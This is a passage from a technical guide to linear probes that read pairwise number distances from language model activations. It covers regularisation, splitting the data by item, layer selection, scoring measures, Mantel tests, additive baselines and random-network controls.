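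The remedy is to standardise each entry by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Tsatsos calculated both from the training prompts only, so that no information about the test prompts could leak into the probe. Standardising does not change which functions an affine probe can compute, because dividing each fitted weight by its entry's standard deviation and adjusting the constant gives a probe on raw activations with identical outputs.

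A suitable λ depends on this scaling and on the amount of data, so copying λ = 1 from another paper is risky. With 9,500 standardised training pairs, ridge multiplies the weight of an entry that is uncorrelated with the others by 9,500/(9,500 + λ). Setting λ = 1 leaves that weight almost unchanged, while λ = 9,500 halves it. The entries of real activations are correlated, and ridge shrinks the weights much more along directions in which the activations barely vary. It is better to try powers of ten, perhaps from 1 to 1,000,000, and choose the value with the lowest error on validation pairs that are separate from the training and test pairs.

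Marjieh and colleagues instead used Adam, which adjusts the weights in many small steps. Without a penalty, enough steps would bring the probe close to ordinary least squares. Stopping early has an effect broadly similar to ridge, because this kind of training tends to fit the directions with the most variation first. Validation data should determine the number of steps. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) trained some probes with Adam until the validation error levelled off.

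Adam is useful when the data don't fit in memory. For an affine probe with squared error, ridge regression is easier to reproduce because each λ has only one solution. Adam's result also depends on the learning rate, batch size and stopping point.

### Why the fit on training pairs means nothing

A probe with 4,096 weights will fit 9,500 training pairs fairly well even if the activations are unrelated to the distances. Least squares will find a weighted sum of the activation entries that happens to follow the distances in those pairs.

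How well it fits is easy to work out. Think of the 9,500 distances, with their average removed, as a single point in a space of about 9,500 dimensions. The outputs that the probe can produce for those pairs form a flat subspace with 4,096 dimensions, and least squares picks the point in that subspace closest to the distances. If the distances are pure noise, the subspace captures on average a share of 4,096/9,500 of their squared length. That share is the R² on the training pairs, so the training correlation is about

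√(4096/9500) = .66

With 4,097 training pairs or fewer, least squares can normally fit any set of distances perfectly, even if the correlation on new pairs would be about zero. Refitting the probe to shuffled distances shows the same effect on real activations.

By coincidence, the string probe in the number experiment scored .650. Fitting noise cannot explain this score, because almost all of the pairs it was measured on were new to the probe. The same score on the training pairs would have been worthless as evidence, because the probe could have reached it by fitting noise.

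Fitting noise makes a probe's predictions on new pairs worse even when there is a real signal. Some part of the distance can't be predicted by any affine function of the activations. If that part behaves like random noise and the activations are Gaussian, unpenalised least squares gives a squared error of about 57% of the noise variance on the training pairs and about 176% on new pairs. This is the main reason to use a penalty or early stopping.

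### New pairs and new numbers

Marjieh and colleagues use 9,500 training pairs drawn from 1,000 numbers, so each number appears about 19 times, and the chance that a given number never appears is less than one in a hundred million. A test set drawn the same way therefore contains new pairs but no new numbers.

This leaves a loophole, because if the activation identifies each number, an affine probe can learn a separate correction for each one from its 19 or so appearances. For instance, the number 3 has a Log-Linear distance close to 1 from almost every other number up to 999, so its presence alone is strong evidence that the distance is large. These corrections also work on new pairs if the numbers in them appeared in training.

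Splitting the data by item keeps the test numbers out of the training pairs. The researcher divides the numbers before forming any pairs, for example into 600 for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing, and then pairs numbers only within each group. A good test score then shows that the probe works for numbers it was not trained on.

Biologists met the same problem when predicting which proteins bind to each other, since their inputs are also pairs. *SPRINT*, a paper on one such prediction program, reports Park and Marcotte's observation that every method did significantly better on test pairs whose proteins both appeared in the training data. Nearly every pair in essentially all the earlier test sets was of this kind. In a large database of human protein interactions, only 19.2% of pairs were, while 49.2% had one protein in the training data and 31.6% had none. *On protocols and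 measures for the validation of supervised methods*, which covers biological networks more generally, warns that splitting by pairs usually gives overly optimistic estimates, and describes scoring the groups of pairs separately.

For the number experiment, the groups would look like this if 200 of the 1,000 numbers never occurred in training:

| Numbers in the test pair | Share of all pairs | What memorisation could still explain |
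| --- | --- | --- |
| Both occur in training, but not together | 64% | Corrections for both numbers |
| One occurs in training | 32% | A correction for one number |
| Neither occurs in training | 4% | Nothing specific to either number |

A large drop from the top row to the bottom row would suggest that the probe relies on memorised numbers. An item split does not rule out general rules such as "small numbers are far from everything", which carry over to new numbers and require no comparison.

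There is evidence that probes can carry over to new numbers. Kadlčík and colleagues decoded the value of each number from 0 to 999 from its embedding, using 20 rotating splits that each held out about 50 numbers. A model has only one embedding per number, so no test number appeared in the training set. A probe built around sine waves was nearly always right in most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models they tested, and it usually beat a plain affine probe. The embeddings are therefore regular enough for a probe to do more than memorise. These results concern single numbers, though, and a pair readout might still fail on new numbers because an affine function is too simple.

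When the numbers are long, splitting the data by pairs can have the same effect as splitting it by item. Yuchi and colleagues used 1,400 pairs of numbers for each length from two to nine digits, and divided the resulting questions into 8,000 for training, 1,600 for validation and 1,600 for testing. Nine-digit numbers hardly ever repeat, so nearly all of those in the test questions are absent from the training questions. But there are only 90 two-digit numbers, so each occurs about 30 times on average.

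Holding out random numbers is still a fairly easy test, because the training set will often contain 511 and 513 when 512 is missing. Holding out a whole range, such as 400 to 499, is harder. Distances within that range never exceed .2, so the correlation there is not comparable with the one for the full range. Pairing the held-out numbers with numbers outside the range avoids this problem, but then one number in each pair comes from the training set.

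Other kinds of items have natural groups to hold out. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests, using a dataset that matches requests like "How can I kill a person?" with harmless ones like "How can I kill a Python process?". Each test group contained both harmful and harmless requests, so the probe could not succeed by recognising alarming words it had seen in training.

### Choosing a layer

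The safest procedure is to fit a probe at every layer for every candidate λ, keep the probe that does best on the validation pairs, and score only that probe on the test pairs. Yuchi and colleagues chose their layers this way.

Marjieh and colleagues chose layer 25 from a curve plotted on test data, which may have inflated that layer's correlation, but probably not by much. If the test set consisted of the 500 pairs left over from the original 10,000, picking the best of 32 layers would raise the correlation by chance by about .02 if it was near .9, and by about .05 if it was near .65. These estimates are probably too high, because they assume that the layers vary independently, and neighbouring layers do not. The final evaluation should be affected even less, because it used far more pairs, most of which were not used to choose the layer.

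The best layer is often poorly determined. Tsatsos split the data in eight ways and chose a layer separately for each split. For Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23. Using one fixed layer gave nearly the same results, so many layers must have been about equally good. The result for layer 25 in the number experiment is similarly weak evidence that anything special happens at that layer. The layer with the best probe may also differ from the one where removing the distance would most affect the model's answer.

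For this reason, researchers should publish the whole curve. Layers of the same model can differ greatly. Wolfram and Schein took one news text and, at layers 10 and 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, found the ten other texts, out of 2,047, with the most similar activations. The two sets of ten had no text in common.

How the probe's score changes across layers is also informative. In the models Yuchi and colleagues studied, probes for the size of a single number became accurate after several layers, and classifiers for which of two numbers is larger became accurate at later layers. One would expect this order if a model first represents each number and then compares them. A distance probe that reaches its full score in layers before single numbers can be decoded would be hard to explain.

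The start of the curve also provides a check for mistakes. At entry 0, the activation at the final colon is the colon's embedding, which is identical in every prompt, so a probe there can only output a constant. If its predictions vary with the distance, the researcher has recorded the wrong token or mislabelled the layers.

### Checklist

These checks apply equally to a new experiment and to a published one:

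- Every prompt follows the model's chat template and ends with the same token.
- Both orders of each pair are in the data, and always in the same split.
- The write-up identifies the exact activation, including how it numbers the layers and what happens at the last one.
- The distance code gives .302 and 1 for 331 and 231, and .073 and 2 for 331 and 357.
- The means and standard deviations come from training pairs, and λ or the stopping point from validation pairs.
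- All reported correlations come from pairs outside the training set.
- Pairs of unseen items have their own score.
- The layer choice rests on validation pairs, and the full curve is available.

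## Scoring the probe's outputs against the true distances

Most papers score a probe with a single correlation between its outputs and the true distances. Marjieh and colleagues computed this correlation over 250,000 outputs per probe. It is a reasonable headline number, but it doesn't reflect several kinds of error, some of which matter a lot for a probe meant to measure distance.

### Correlation, rank correlation, R² and absolute error

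Let dₖ be the true distance for test pair k, pₖ the probe's output, and d̄ and p̄ their averages. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(dₖ − d̄)(pₖ − p̄) / √(Σ(dₖ − d̄)² · Σ(pₖ − p̄)²)

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the probe's outputs p follow a straight line when plotted against the true distances d, but not whether that line is p = d. If a probe's outputs equal 0.5d + 0.2, the correlation is exactly 1, but the probe gives a distance of 0.2 for two identical numbers and 0.7 for a pair whose true distance is 1. Its output is correct only when the true distance is 0.4.

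A rank correlation ignores even more because it uses only the order of the values. Spearman's version replaces each value with its rank and then applies the Pearson formula. Kendall's tau compares the test pairs two at a time and is the share the probe orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) uses Spearman's version, counting each pair of items once. A rank correlation is sensible when only the order of the distances is meaningful, as with human ratings, but the sizes of Log-Linear distances are meaningful too.

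R² does penalise a wrong scale. On test pairs it is

R² = 1 − Σ(dₖ − pₖ)² / Σ(dₖ − d̄)²

so a probe that always outputs the average distance scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. On new pairs R² can never exceed r². The gap between them is the part of the error that stretching and shifting the outputs would repair. The mean absolute error, the average of |dₖ − pₖ|, is easier to interpret because it is in the units of the distance itself, but it means little without a baseline.

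The table applies these measures to four invented probes for Log-Linear distance, tested on all 250,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 499.

| Probe output | Pearson | Spearman | R² | Mean absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5d + 0.2 | 1 | 1 | .72 | .13 |
| d² | .97 | 1 | .60 | .17 |
| d, except 0.5 whenever the numbers are at most 10 apart | .95 | .95 | .89 | .02 |
| Always 0.5 | undefined | undefined | 0 | .25 |

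The first three all have a higher Pearson correlation than the .917 of the real integer probe.

A probe's error can grow while its correlation with the true distances stays high. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained metric probes to predict the number of steps between two nodes of a branching tree. They trained the probes on small trees and tested them on deeper ones. In the middle-to-late layers, the correlation stayed high for problems the model had solved, but the squared error was noticeably larger. The researchers point out that deeper trees contain longer distances, which may explain part of the increase.

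Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, found a similar contrast with single numbers. Their probes predicted log₂ x for numbers of two to ten digits. The correlations were high at every layer, but fewer than half of the predictions at each layer fell within 1% of the true number. Both results are possible because the targets span about 30 units, while a 1% error is only 0.014 of a unit, too small to noticeably affect the correlation. In the earliest layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the predictions for numbers of the same length tended to form a flat line, so the probe was mostly reading how many digits the number had.

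Poor precision may result from the probe's form. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) tried to read whole numbers up to 2,000 from Llama 3 8B by placing them around one large circle, and succeeded less than 1% of the time. When they gave each decimal digit its own circle, they recovered every digit in 91% of cases. Kadlčík and colleagues conclude from their sine-wave probes that earlier work strongly underestimated how precisely models represent numbers. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) extends this result from embeddings to the layers of six models reading ordinary text.

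### Close pairs

Close pairs barely affect the score because there are so few of them. Of the 250,000 pairs, 4.2% differ by at most 10, including the 0.2% that are a number paired with itself. A probe that assigned the maximum distance of 1 to these identical pairs but was otherwise perfect would still reach a correlation of .988.

A probe may fail to separate close pairs, such as 121 and 122, even when the model can tell them apart. Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers was larger, using pairs from 0 to 999 that differed in a single digit. The model was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds.

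*DREAMS* (2025), a paper on drawing maps of large datasets, uses the correlation of pairwise distances to measure global structure only, and measures local structure by whether points keep their nearest neighbours. We can apply the same local check to the probe by counting how many of the ten numbers it places closest to 250 are truly among the ten closest.

The most direct remedy is to report the error separately for each band of true distance. Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Match and Correct* for OpenFold, a model that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. OpenFold keeps a separate vector for each pair of positions in a protein, so a linear probe that predicts distance from that vector closely resembles a pair readout. Their main probe's R² barely changed between layers 18 and 33, from .83 to .84, even though the error at short range, for positions 5 to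 10 ångströms apart, grew steadily between layers 20 and 30 for all four kinds of probe they tried.

For Log-Linear distance, a sensible first band runs from 0 to .05 and contains 5% of the pairs. Mean absolute error is the right measure within a band because R² is unreliable when the target barely varies. Khire and colleagues note this problem for neighbouring positions in a protein, which are nearly always 3.8 ångströms apart. The average of pₖ − dₖ is also worth reporting for each band because it shows whether the probe systematically overestimates short distances.

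Another option is to score one item at a time. Opitz and Michail took each measurement phrase in turn as an anchor, ranked the others by their true distance from it and by the embedding model's distance, and averaged Kendall's tau over the anchors. The best of their 24 models reached .50, or about 75% of comparisons ordered correctly, against 50% for guessing. Scoring a pair readout by anchor also prevents the probe from scoring higher just by detecting that the anchor is far from most numbers, which can raise an overall correlation even if the probe doesn't compare the two items.

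### A target with only four values

Levenshtein distance is harder to correlate with than Log-Linear distance. Among the 250,000 pairs it takes only four values, in very unequal proportions:

| Levenshtein distance | Share of pairs |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 35.7% |
| 3 | 59.1% |

A probe can correlate perfectly with Levenshtein distance only if it gives every pair at the same distance exactly the same output. An affine probe cannot round its outputs, so they spread out unless the activations already fall into four clusters, one for each distance. If a probe never put pairs at different distances in the wrong order, but its outputs spread evenly over a range, its Pearson correlation with Levenshtein distance would be only .85 and its Spearman correlation .86. The string probe's .650 is still well below that, but the gap between .650 and the integer probe's .917 exaggerates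 how much worse the string probe did.

The uneven proportions also allow a crude probe to score well. A probe that could tell only whether two numbers were exactly three edits apart would have a correlation of .93, even though it would give 200 and 200 the same output as 200 and 310. Results are more informative if they include the average output at each of the four distances and the AUROC for neighbouring distances. For distances 1 and 2, the AUROC is how often a random pair at distance 1 gets a lower output than a random pair at distance 2.

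### Does the output behave like a distance?

A true distance is the same in both directions, is zero between an item and itself, and obeys the triangle inequality, so going directly from x to z is never longer than going through y. Log-Linear and Levenshtein distance both meet these conditions. The formula w·h + b doesn't enforce any of them, so each can be used to test the probe.

A test for symmetry should compare the probe's outputs for (x, y) and (y, x) before they are averaged, because averaging hides part of the error. If the two outputs differ by 2a, averaging them lowers the mean squared error for that pair by a². A paper that averages the outputs should therefore also report the score before averaging. Khire and colleagues avoided the problem by joining the vectors for (x, y) and (y, x) into one input, in a fixed order, so that each pair had a single prediction.

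The 500 pairs of identical numbers test self-distance. Some error is expected, because least squares pulls predictions towards the average, making short distances too long and long ones too short. If the relationship is roughly linear, a well-calibrated probe with a correlation of .917 will give identical numbers an average distance of about .08. The string probe, with a correlation of .650, would give them an average of about 1.5 edits, and pairs at the maximum distance about 2.7. An output much larger than expected for identical numbers would suggest that the probe has not found a comparison.

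A computer can check the triangle inequality on every one of the roughly 20.7 million triples that 500 numbers give. Khire and colleagues recorded the share of triples that violated it and the size of each violation. They also built a baseline by shuffling the probe's errors among pairs with similar true distances. The real outputs had far fewer violations than the shuffled ones at every layer, so the errors were not independent noise.

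Passing the triangle test is weak evidence on its own, since a probe that always outputs 0.5 passes for any three different numbers. More generally, outputs can't violate the triangle inequality when the largest is less than twice the smallest. If most of the string probe's outputs lie between 1.5 and 2.7, they will pass mainly because the probe has compressed the distances into a narrow range.

### 250,000 pairs from 500 numbers

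Marjieh and colleagues report that all their correlations have p < 0.00001. An ordinary p-value treats the 250,000 pairs as independent observations, and under that assumption any correlation above about .009 would have a p-value that low. But the pairs come from only 500 numbers. The number 7 appears in 999 of them, and if the probe misreads 7, all 999 outputs may be wrong.

A score of .917 is clearly above chance, even without a p-value. The dependence among the distances matters for smaller effects, for experiments with 20 or 30 items, and for comparisons between close scores, such as the string probe's .650 with its target and its .667 with the integer probe.

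The Mantel test handles the dependence by shuffling items instead of pairs. Nathan Mantel introduced it in 1967 to detect clusters of cancer cases in space and time. Here it is on a small table, with four numbers and invented probe outputs, averaged over the two orders:

| Pair | True distance | Probe output | True distance after swapping 10 and 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 and 20 | .50 | .45 | .80 |
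| 10 and 25 | .60 | .55 | .75 |
| 10 and 100 | .90 | .80 | .90 |
| 20 and 25 | .20 | .30 | .20 |
| 20 and 100 | .80 | .85 | .50 |
| 25 and 100 | .75 | .65 | .60 |

The correlation between the true distances and the outputs is .95. Swapping the labels 10 and 100 in the table of true distances, with the outputs unchanged, lowers it to .44. Every distance moves with its items, as the last column shows. The four items have 24 possible orders, including the original, and only the original gives a correlation as high as .95. The next best order, which swaps 20 and 25, gives .88. The p-value is the share of orders with a correlation at least as high as the original's, which is 1/24, or about .042.

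Shuffling the six pairs freely would give a p-value of about .003, since two of the 720 possible shuffles reach .95 or more. That p-value is 15 times too small because the number 100 is far from all three of the others. Shuffling pairs breaks up this pattern, while shuffling items preserves it.

Five hundred items have too many possible orders to list, so in practice one draws perhaps 9,999 at random, counts how many give a correlation at least as high as the observed one, adds one for the original order, and divides by 10,000.

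### What the Mantel test does not exclude

A small p-value means that random relabelling would rarely produce so strong a relationship between the outputs and the true distances, but it doesn't show what the relationship is. A probe that had learned only that small numbers are far from everything would pass the test. A probe that perfectly recovered string distance would probably also pass a test against Log-Linear distance, because the two distances correlate at .266. So would a probe that had memorised a correction for each number, if the tested numbers appeared in training.

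The test can also give false positives. It assumes that, if there were no relationship, every order of the items would be equally plausible. *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (Guillot and Rousset, 2011) simulated two unrelated quantities that each varied smoothly across a map, so that nearby places had similar values. With 50 places and the smoothest variation tried, the test gave false positives 25% to 40% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With 200 places, the rate rose to as much as 55%. Shuffling destroys the smoothness, so the shuffled tables are a poor guide to what unrelated but smooth quantities would produce. Controlling for geographical distance with a partial correlation did not solve the problem.

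Numbers have a natural order, which could affect the test in the same way as positions on a map. If some property of the activations changes gradually from 1 to 499 for reasons unrelated to the comparison, the Mantel test may produce a result that looks like evidence of a distance.

### Resampling items

A confidence interval needs the same care as a p-value. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2021) studied this for tables of distances between brain responses, using a method that draws a new set of items, with replacement, from the original set.

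With the four numbers above, one draw might be 10, 25, 25 and 100. These four items form six pairs, but one pairs 25 with itself, only because 25 was drawn twice. Schütt and colleagues leave such pairs out. The other five are 10 and 25 (twice), 10 and 100, and 25 and 100 (twice), and across them the probe's distances and the true distances have a correlation of .99. The correlation varies from draw to draw, and after a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the values form the interval.

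In simulations by Schütt and colleagues, this method estimated the uncertainty accurately with 40 or more items and overstated it with fewer. The researchers also compared two models that were equally good over a large pool of items, using only a small sample from it. Tests that ignored the choice of items falsely found a difference between the models in up to 60% of cases.

Two probes or layers can be compared by calculating both correlations on the same draws and taking the interval of their difference. Khire and colleagues resampled whole proteins 2,000 times and used the same draws at every layer, but they give intervals for each layer's average, not for the differences between layers. Intervals from such resampling treat the probe as fixed, so measuring how much the result depends on the training pairs requires refitting the probe on different training sets.

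### Maps of the outputs

MDS builds a map from the probe's outputs alone, whether or not they are proper distances. The usual preparation hides violations by averaging the two orders of each pair, setting self-distances to zero and raising negative outputs to zero, so the symmetry and self-distance checks have to come first. Fitting the map then averages out much of the remaining error, because 500 points in two dimensions have only 1,000 coordinates to fit 124,750 distances. Khire and colleagues could rebuild the rough overall shape of a typical protein by layer 9, well before their probe's R² reached its plateau. They reported the stress of each reconstruction, which measures how far the distances in the map differ from the probe's outputs. A two-dimensional map of numbers needs to be reported with its stress too.

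The target distance can create striking shapes by itself. Log-Linear distance levels off at 1, so 1 and 10 are .9 apart, as are 10 and 100, but 1 and 100 are only .99 apart. If the three points lay on a straight line, 1 and 100 would be 1.8 apart. The points instead form a nearly equilateral triangle, with an angle of about 67° at 10.

With many points, the bend becomes a smooth curve. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) proved that the first two coordinates of the map approximately trace a horseshoe when the points are evenly spaced on a line and the dissimilarity is 1 − exp(−distance). This is the Log-Linear formula with position in place of log x. They also mapped votes in the US House of Representatives from 2005 and found two horseshoes, one for each party, although their model of the votes needed only a single left-to-right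 scale within each party. The method produced the curve, though the order along it was meaningful.

Whole numbers are evenly spaced in x, not in log x, so the exact shape will differ from the one Diaconis and colleagues derived. The practical solution is to draw a second map from the true distances, with the same items and settings, and compare it with the map of the outputs. For the string probe, the second map would use the true Levenshtein distances. The researchers' choice of target distance is enough to explain any bend or cluster that appears in both maps.

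## How much correlation needs no comparison of the two items

A pair readout can reach a fairly high correlation even if the model never compares the two numbers. Small numbers have a large Log-Linear distance from almost all other numbers, while numbers around 600 are fairly close to many others. If the activation only identifies both numbers, a probe can learn a typical distance for each and add the two distances. The best additive readout has a correlation of .667 with the true Log-Linear distances.

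### What each number predicts by itself

The figure of .667 does not come from Marjieh and colleagues or any other published source, so the calculation is worth showing in full.

If we divide every number by 1,000, x and y are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The similarity s, the smaller number divided by the larger, is easier to work with than Log-Linear distance. That distance is 1 − s, so the correlations are the same size for both. The similarity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12.

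Now fix x and average the similarity over all y. When y is below x, the similarity is y/x, and when y is above x, it is x/y. The average is

m(x) = ∫₀ˣ (y/x) dy + ∫ₓ¹ (x/y) dy = x(1/2 − ln x)

The mean of m(x) over all x is 1/2, and the mean of its square is 1/12 + 1/9 + 2/27 = 29/108. The variance of m(x) is therefore 29/108 − 1/4 = 1/54.

Because x and y are independent, the best additive readout is m(x) + m(y) − 1/2, with a variance of 2/54. The share of the variance it explains is

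(2/54) / (1/12) = 4/9

and the square root of 4/9 is .667.

In terms of distance, the readout adds the average distances of the two numbers and subtracts .5. Some of these averages are:

| Number | Average Log-Linear distance from numbers up to 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | .98 |
| 100 | .72 |
| 300 | .49 |
| 600 | .39 |
| 999 | .50 |

Even with a correlation of .667, the readout's individual predictions often make no sense. It predicts a distance of .66 from 200 to itself, and a distance of 1.45 between 3 and 5, although their true distance is .4 and no Log-Linear distance can exceed 1.

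An affine probe could easily learn such a readout, since the activation has 4,096 entries, enough for a separate direction for each of the 1,000 numbers in each of the two positions.

In the number experiment, an additive probe would have done slightly worse, because the training pairs came from 0 to 999 and the test pairs from 0 to 499. For example, the probe would learn the typical distance between 450 and the other numbers when 450 is near the middle of the range, but would be tested when 450 is near the top. The same kind of calculation gives a correlation of about .59. Estimating the typical distances from only 9,500 pairs would lower the correlation slightly more.

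### The baseline depends on the distance

The plain difference |x − y| has a variance of 1/18. Its average for a fixed x is x² − x + 1/2, which has a variance of 1/180. The best additive readout therefore explains (2/180)/(1/18) = 1/5 of the variance, so its correlation with |x − y| is .447.

For strings of a fixed width, the number of mismatched digits has no additive part. If every number from 000 to 999 is equally likely, a random second number matches each digit of the first with probability 1/10. The average number of mismatches is 2.7 whatever the first number is, so knowing one number doesn't help predict the distance.

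| Target distance | Variance an additive readout can explain | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-Linear distance | 4/9 | .667 |
| Plain difference | 1/5 | .447 |
| Digit mismatches, fixed width | 0 | 0 |

The strings in the number experiment have one to three digits, and their average Levenshtein distance varies slightly with length. A small part of the distance is therefore additive, and this part produces a correlation of roughly .1.

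The scores of the two probes are therefore not comparable, because the baseline is about .6 or .67 for the integer probe, which scored .917, and near zero for the string probe, which scored .650. A string probe with a correlation of .5 would be better evidence of a comparison than an integer probe with a correlation of .65.

### What the additive readout leaves unexplained

The baseline weakens the evidence from a score of .917 but does not fully account for it, because an additive readout can score no higher than .667, however well it is trained.

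To see how far, split the true distance into its best additive readout and a remainder, the comparison part, which no additive readout can predict. For Log-Linear distance, the comparison part has 5/9 of the variance. The probe's outputs split in the same way. Let ρ_A be the correlation between the two additive parts and ρ_C the correlation between the two comparison parts. The overall correlation r then obeys

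r² ≤ (4/9)ρ_A² + (5/9)ρ_C²

Suppose the integer probe got the additive part exactly right, so that ρ_A = 1. Since .917² = .841, the inequality becomes

ρ_C² ≥ (.841 − .444) / .556 = .71

The probe must therefore capture at least 71% of the comparison part, and more if its additive part was imperfect. The calculation treats whole numbers as continuous, which makes little difference with 500 of them.

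This bound shows that memorised corrections for each number can't account for any of the 71%, and neither can general rules like "small numbers are far from everything", because both are additive. Memorised pairs can't account for it either, because too few of the test pairs could have been in the training set. The activation at the colon must therefore contain something that depends on both numbers jointly.

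By the same calculation, with an additive baseline of .1, the string probe accounts for at least 41% of the comparison part of Levenshtein distance. Some of this may instead reflect numerical distance, because the two distances overlap.

The integer probe's score of .917 could have come from a model that compared numbers on an ordinary linear scale instead of a logarithmic one. A readout that combined the plain difference |x − y| with the best additive terms would capture 84% of the comparison part of Log-Linear distance and reach a correlation of .956.

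ρ_C can be measured directly from the table of probe outputs. Subtracting the row and column averages from each entry and adding back the overall average removes every additive term. ρ_C is the correlation between the resulting table and the table of true distances after the same adjustment. For the integer probe, it must be at least √.71, or about .845. ρ_C is a better main result to report than the usual correlation, because an additive readout scores nothing on it.

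### Why the absolute value matters

The signed difference log x − log y is additive, so the log₂(a/b) probes of Yuchi and colleagues could in principle predict perfectly even if the model never compares the two items.

Taking the absolute value changes this, as four prompts are enough to show. For any additive readout F,

F(200, 200) + F(300, 300) = F(200, 300) + F(300, 200)

because both sides contain the same four terms. For a true distance, the left side is 0 and the right side is twice the distance between 200 and 300. No additive readout can be right about all four prompts.

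The model itself has to compute the missing step. Two units in an MLP can do this. The first outputs log x − log y when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and the second does the same for log y − log x. Their sum is |log x − log y|. The units in Llama's MLPs follow a smoother curve, but combinations of them can approximate the same function. Attention can also combine the numbers nonlinearly when it matches queries and keys.

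### Comparisons that serve no purpose

Language models seem to compute some comparisons that have no obvious use, so the model might compare the numbers even if the prompt didn't ask how similar they are.

The evidence concerns the exclusive or (XOR) of two yes-or-no features, which is true when exactly one of them is true. XOR is the simplest possible distance, equal to |a − b| for features a and b that are each 0 or 1. It has no additive part when the features are independent and balanced, because knowing one feature doesn't help predict whether the two differ.

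In 2024, Marks, an interpretability researcher, tested whether linear probes could read such XORs from LLaMA-2-13B. The inputs were statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela." Marks prefixed half of them with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:", then probed the layer 14 activation at the final full stop. One probe had to identify whether a statement began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. There is no obvious reason for a model to represent this, yet the probe was almost perfectly accurate on held-out statements.

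The probes for XORs were perfect or nearly perfect in every case Marks tried. In one variation, the inputs were random text followed by "true" or "false" and then by "banana" or "shed". In another, Marks subtracted the average activation separately for statements with and without "not", so that no linear probe could detect "not" by itself, but a probe could still read the XOR.

Other attempts were less successful. A probe that computes "a or b" gets three of the four combinations right, so it can reach 75% accuracy without computing XOR. One informal attempt on a different model, with Amazon reviews, did not exceed 75%. In another, on the much smaller Pythia-70m, probes exceeded 75% only in the last layer.

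Researchers have suggested several explanations:

- A large network might produce many combinations of its inputs by accident. Marks tested this by shuffling the weights of LLaMA-2-13B. Probes could still read the individual features, but the XOR probe no longer beat 75%. A small simulation with random networks gave a more mixed answer, as XORs did become readable when the input contained many copies of each feature.
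- The model might compute many useful features that happen to be slightly related to "a and b", and a probe could add up these weak signals. Marks considered this the most likely explanation, but was not satisfied with it.
- The model might compute each feature slightly differently when the other is present, because the two compete for the same attention heads and MLP units.
- Early layers might compute many combinations in advance, in case later layers need them.

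*Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a more specific mechanism in a toy network that computes "a and b" for many pairs of features. The units that do this also make XOR linearly readable, as a side effect. In the paper's solution, a probe reads a single feature by putting weights of 4, −4, 8/3 and −8/3 on four groups of units, and reads the XOR with weights of 0, 20/3, 20/3 and −40/3 on the same groups. The sum of the squared weights is almost six times as large for the XOR, so a ridge penalty would favour the single feature.

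In the number experiment, which produced the 71%, the activation almost certainly contains a joint function of the two numbers, but that function could be a by-product of other computations. Unlike the XOR experiments, this one asks for a similarity rating, so comparing the numbers would help the model answer. That makes it more likely that the model compares them for that purpose, but it isn't evidence about this particular direction in the activations.

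Two easy checks would help. The first is to put the same pairs into a prompt that asks about something else, such as which of two people wrote the numbers down, and train a new probe there. If the new probe scores just as well, the comparison does not depend on the request for a rating. The second is to measure how much the activations vary along the probe's direction, because a distance that accounts for very little of the variation is more likely to be a by-product. In Marks's data, the presence of "not" lined up with the direction of greatest variation, the presence of "Alice" lined up with the third greatest, and their XOR appeared only from the sixth onward.

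### What untrained networks can do

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any score a probe gets on it must come from the input, the architecture or the probe itself. These scores are often surprisingly high.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, randomly reset all of GPT-2's parameters and then trained probes on it. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 38.8% accuracy, compared with 12.6% for always giving the most common answer. On the trained GPT-2, a linear probe reached 89.6%. Even with random embeddings, each word has its own fixed vector, so a probe can learn which words are usually nouns. Similarly, a probe can learn a typical distance for each number without comparing the two numbers in a pair.

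*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a formal test. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard methods found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon. The test fits the same probe to the real model and to randomised copies of it, then counts the copies that score at least as well. This count gives the p-value as in the Mantel test, so with 20 copies the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about .048.

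The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 randomised copies each:

| Task and model | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomised copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | Every layer much better | No layer distinguishable |
| Parts of speech, BERT | High accuracy, peaking in the middle layers | Only the middle layers better |
| Coordinates of places, Pythia-160m | Much better, even from embeddings alone | Later layers clearly better |

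The third task is the closest to the number experiment, because its randomised copies kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about .45 for latitude and longitude, which fell to about .38 after all the random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones, but much of their score was available from the embeddings alone.

The equivalent test for number pairs would keep Llama's embeddings, randomise its 32 layers, and fit new probes at the colon. Random attention would probably blend the embeddings of all the earlier tokens, so the activation there would contain some information about each number. That should be enough for an additive readout, but it is harder to predict whether it would also be enough for part of the comparison.

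*Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025) gives one reason to think it might. It describes two small networks with 128 units in each hidden layer. Linear probes on those layers classified the training data perfectly both before and after the networks were trained. A wide random layer computes many nonlinear functions of its input, and if the input is simple enough, a weighted sum of those functions can approximate almost any target. A pair of numbers is a very simple input if the embeddings represent size strongly. The failure of XOR probes on the shuffled LLaMA-2-13B is evidence against this, but those features were single words in varied sentences. An experiment with number pairs would be needed to settle the question.

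### Control tasks for distances

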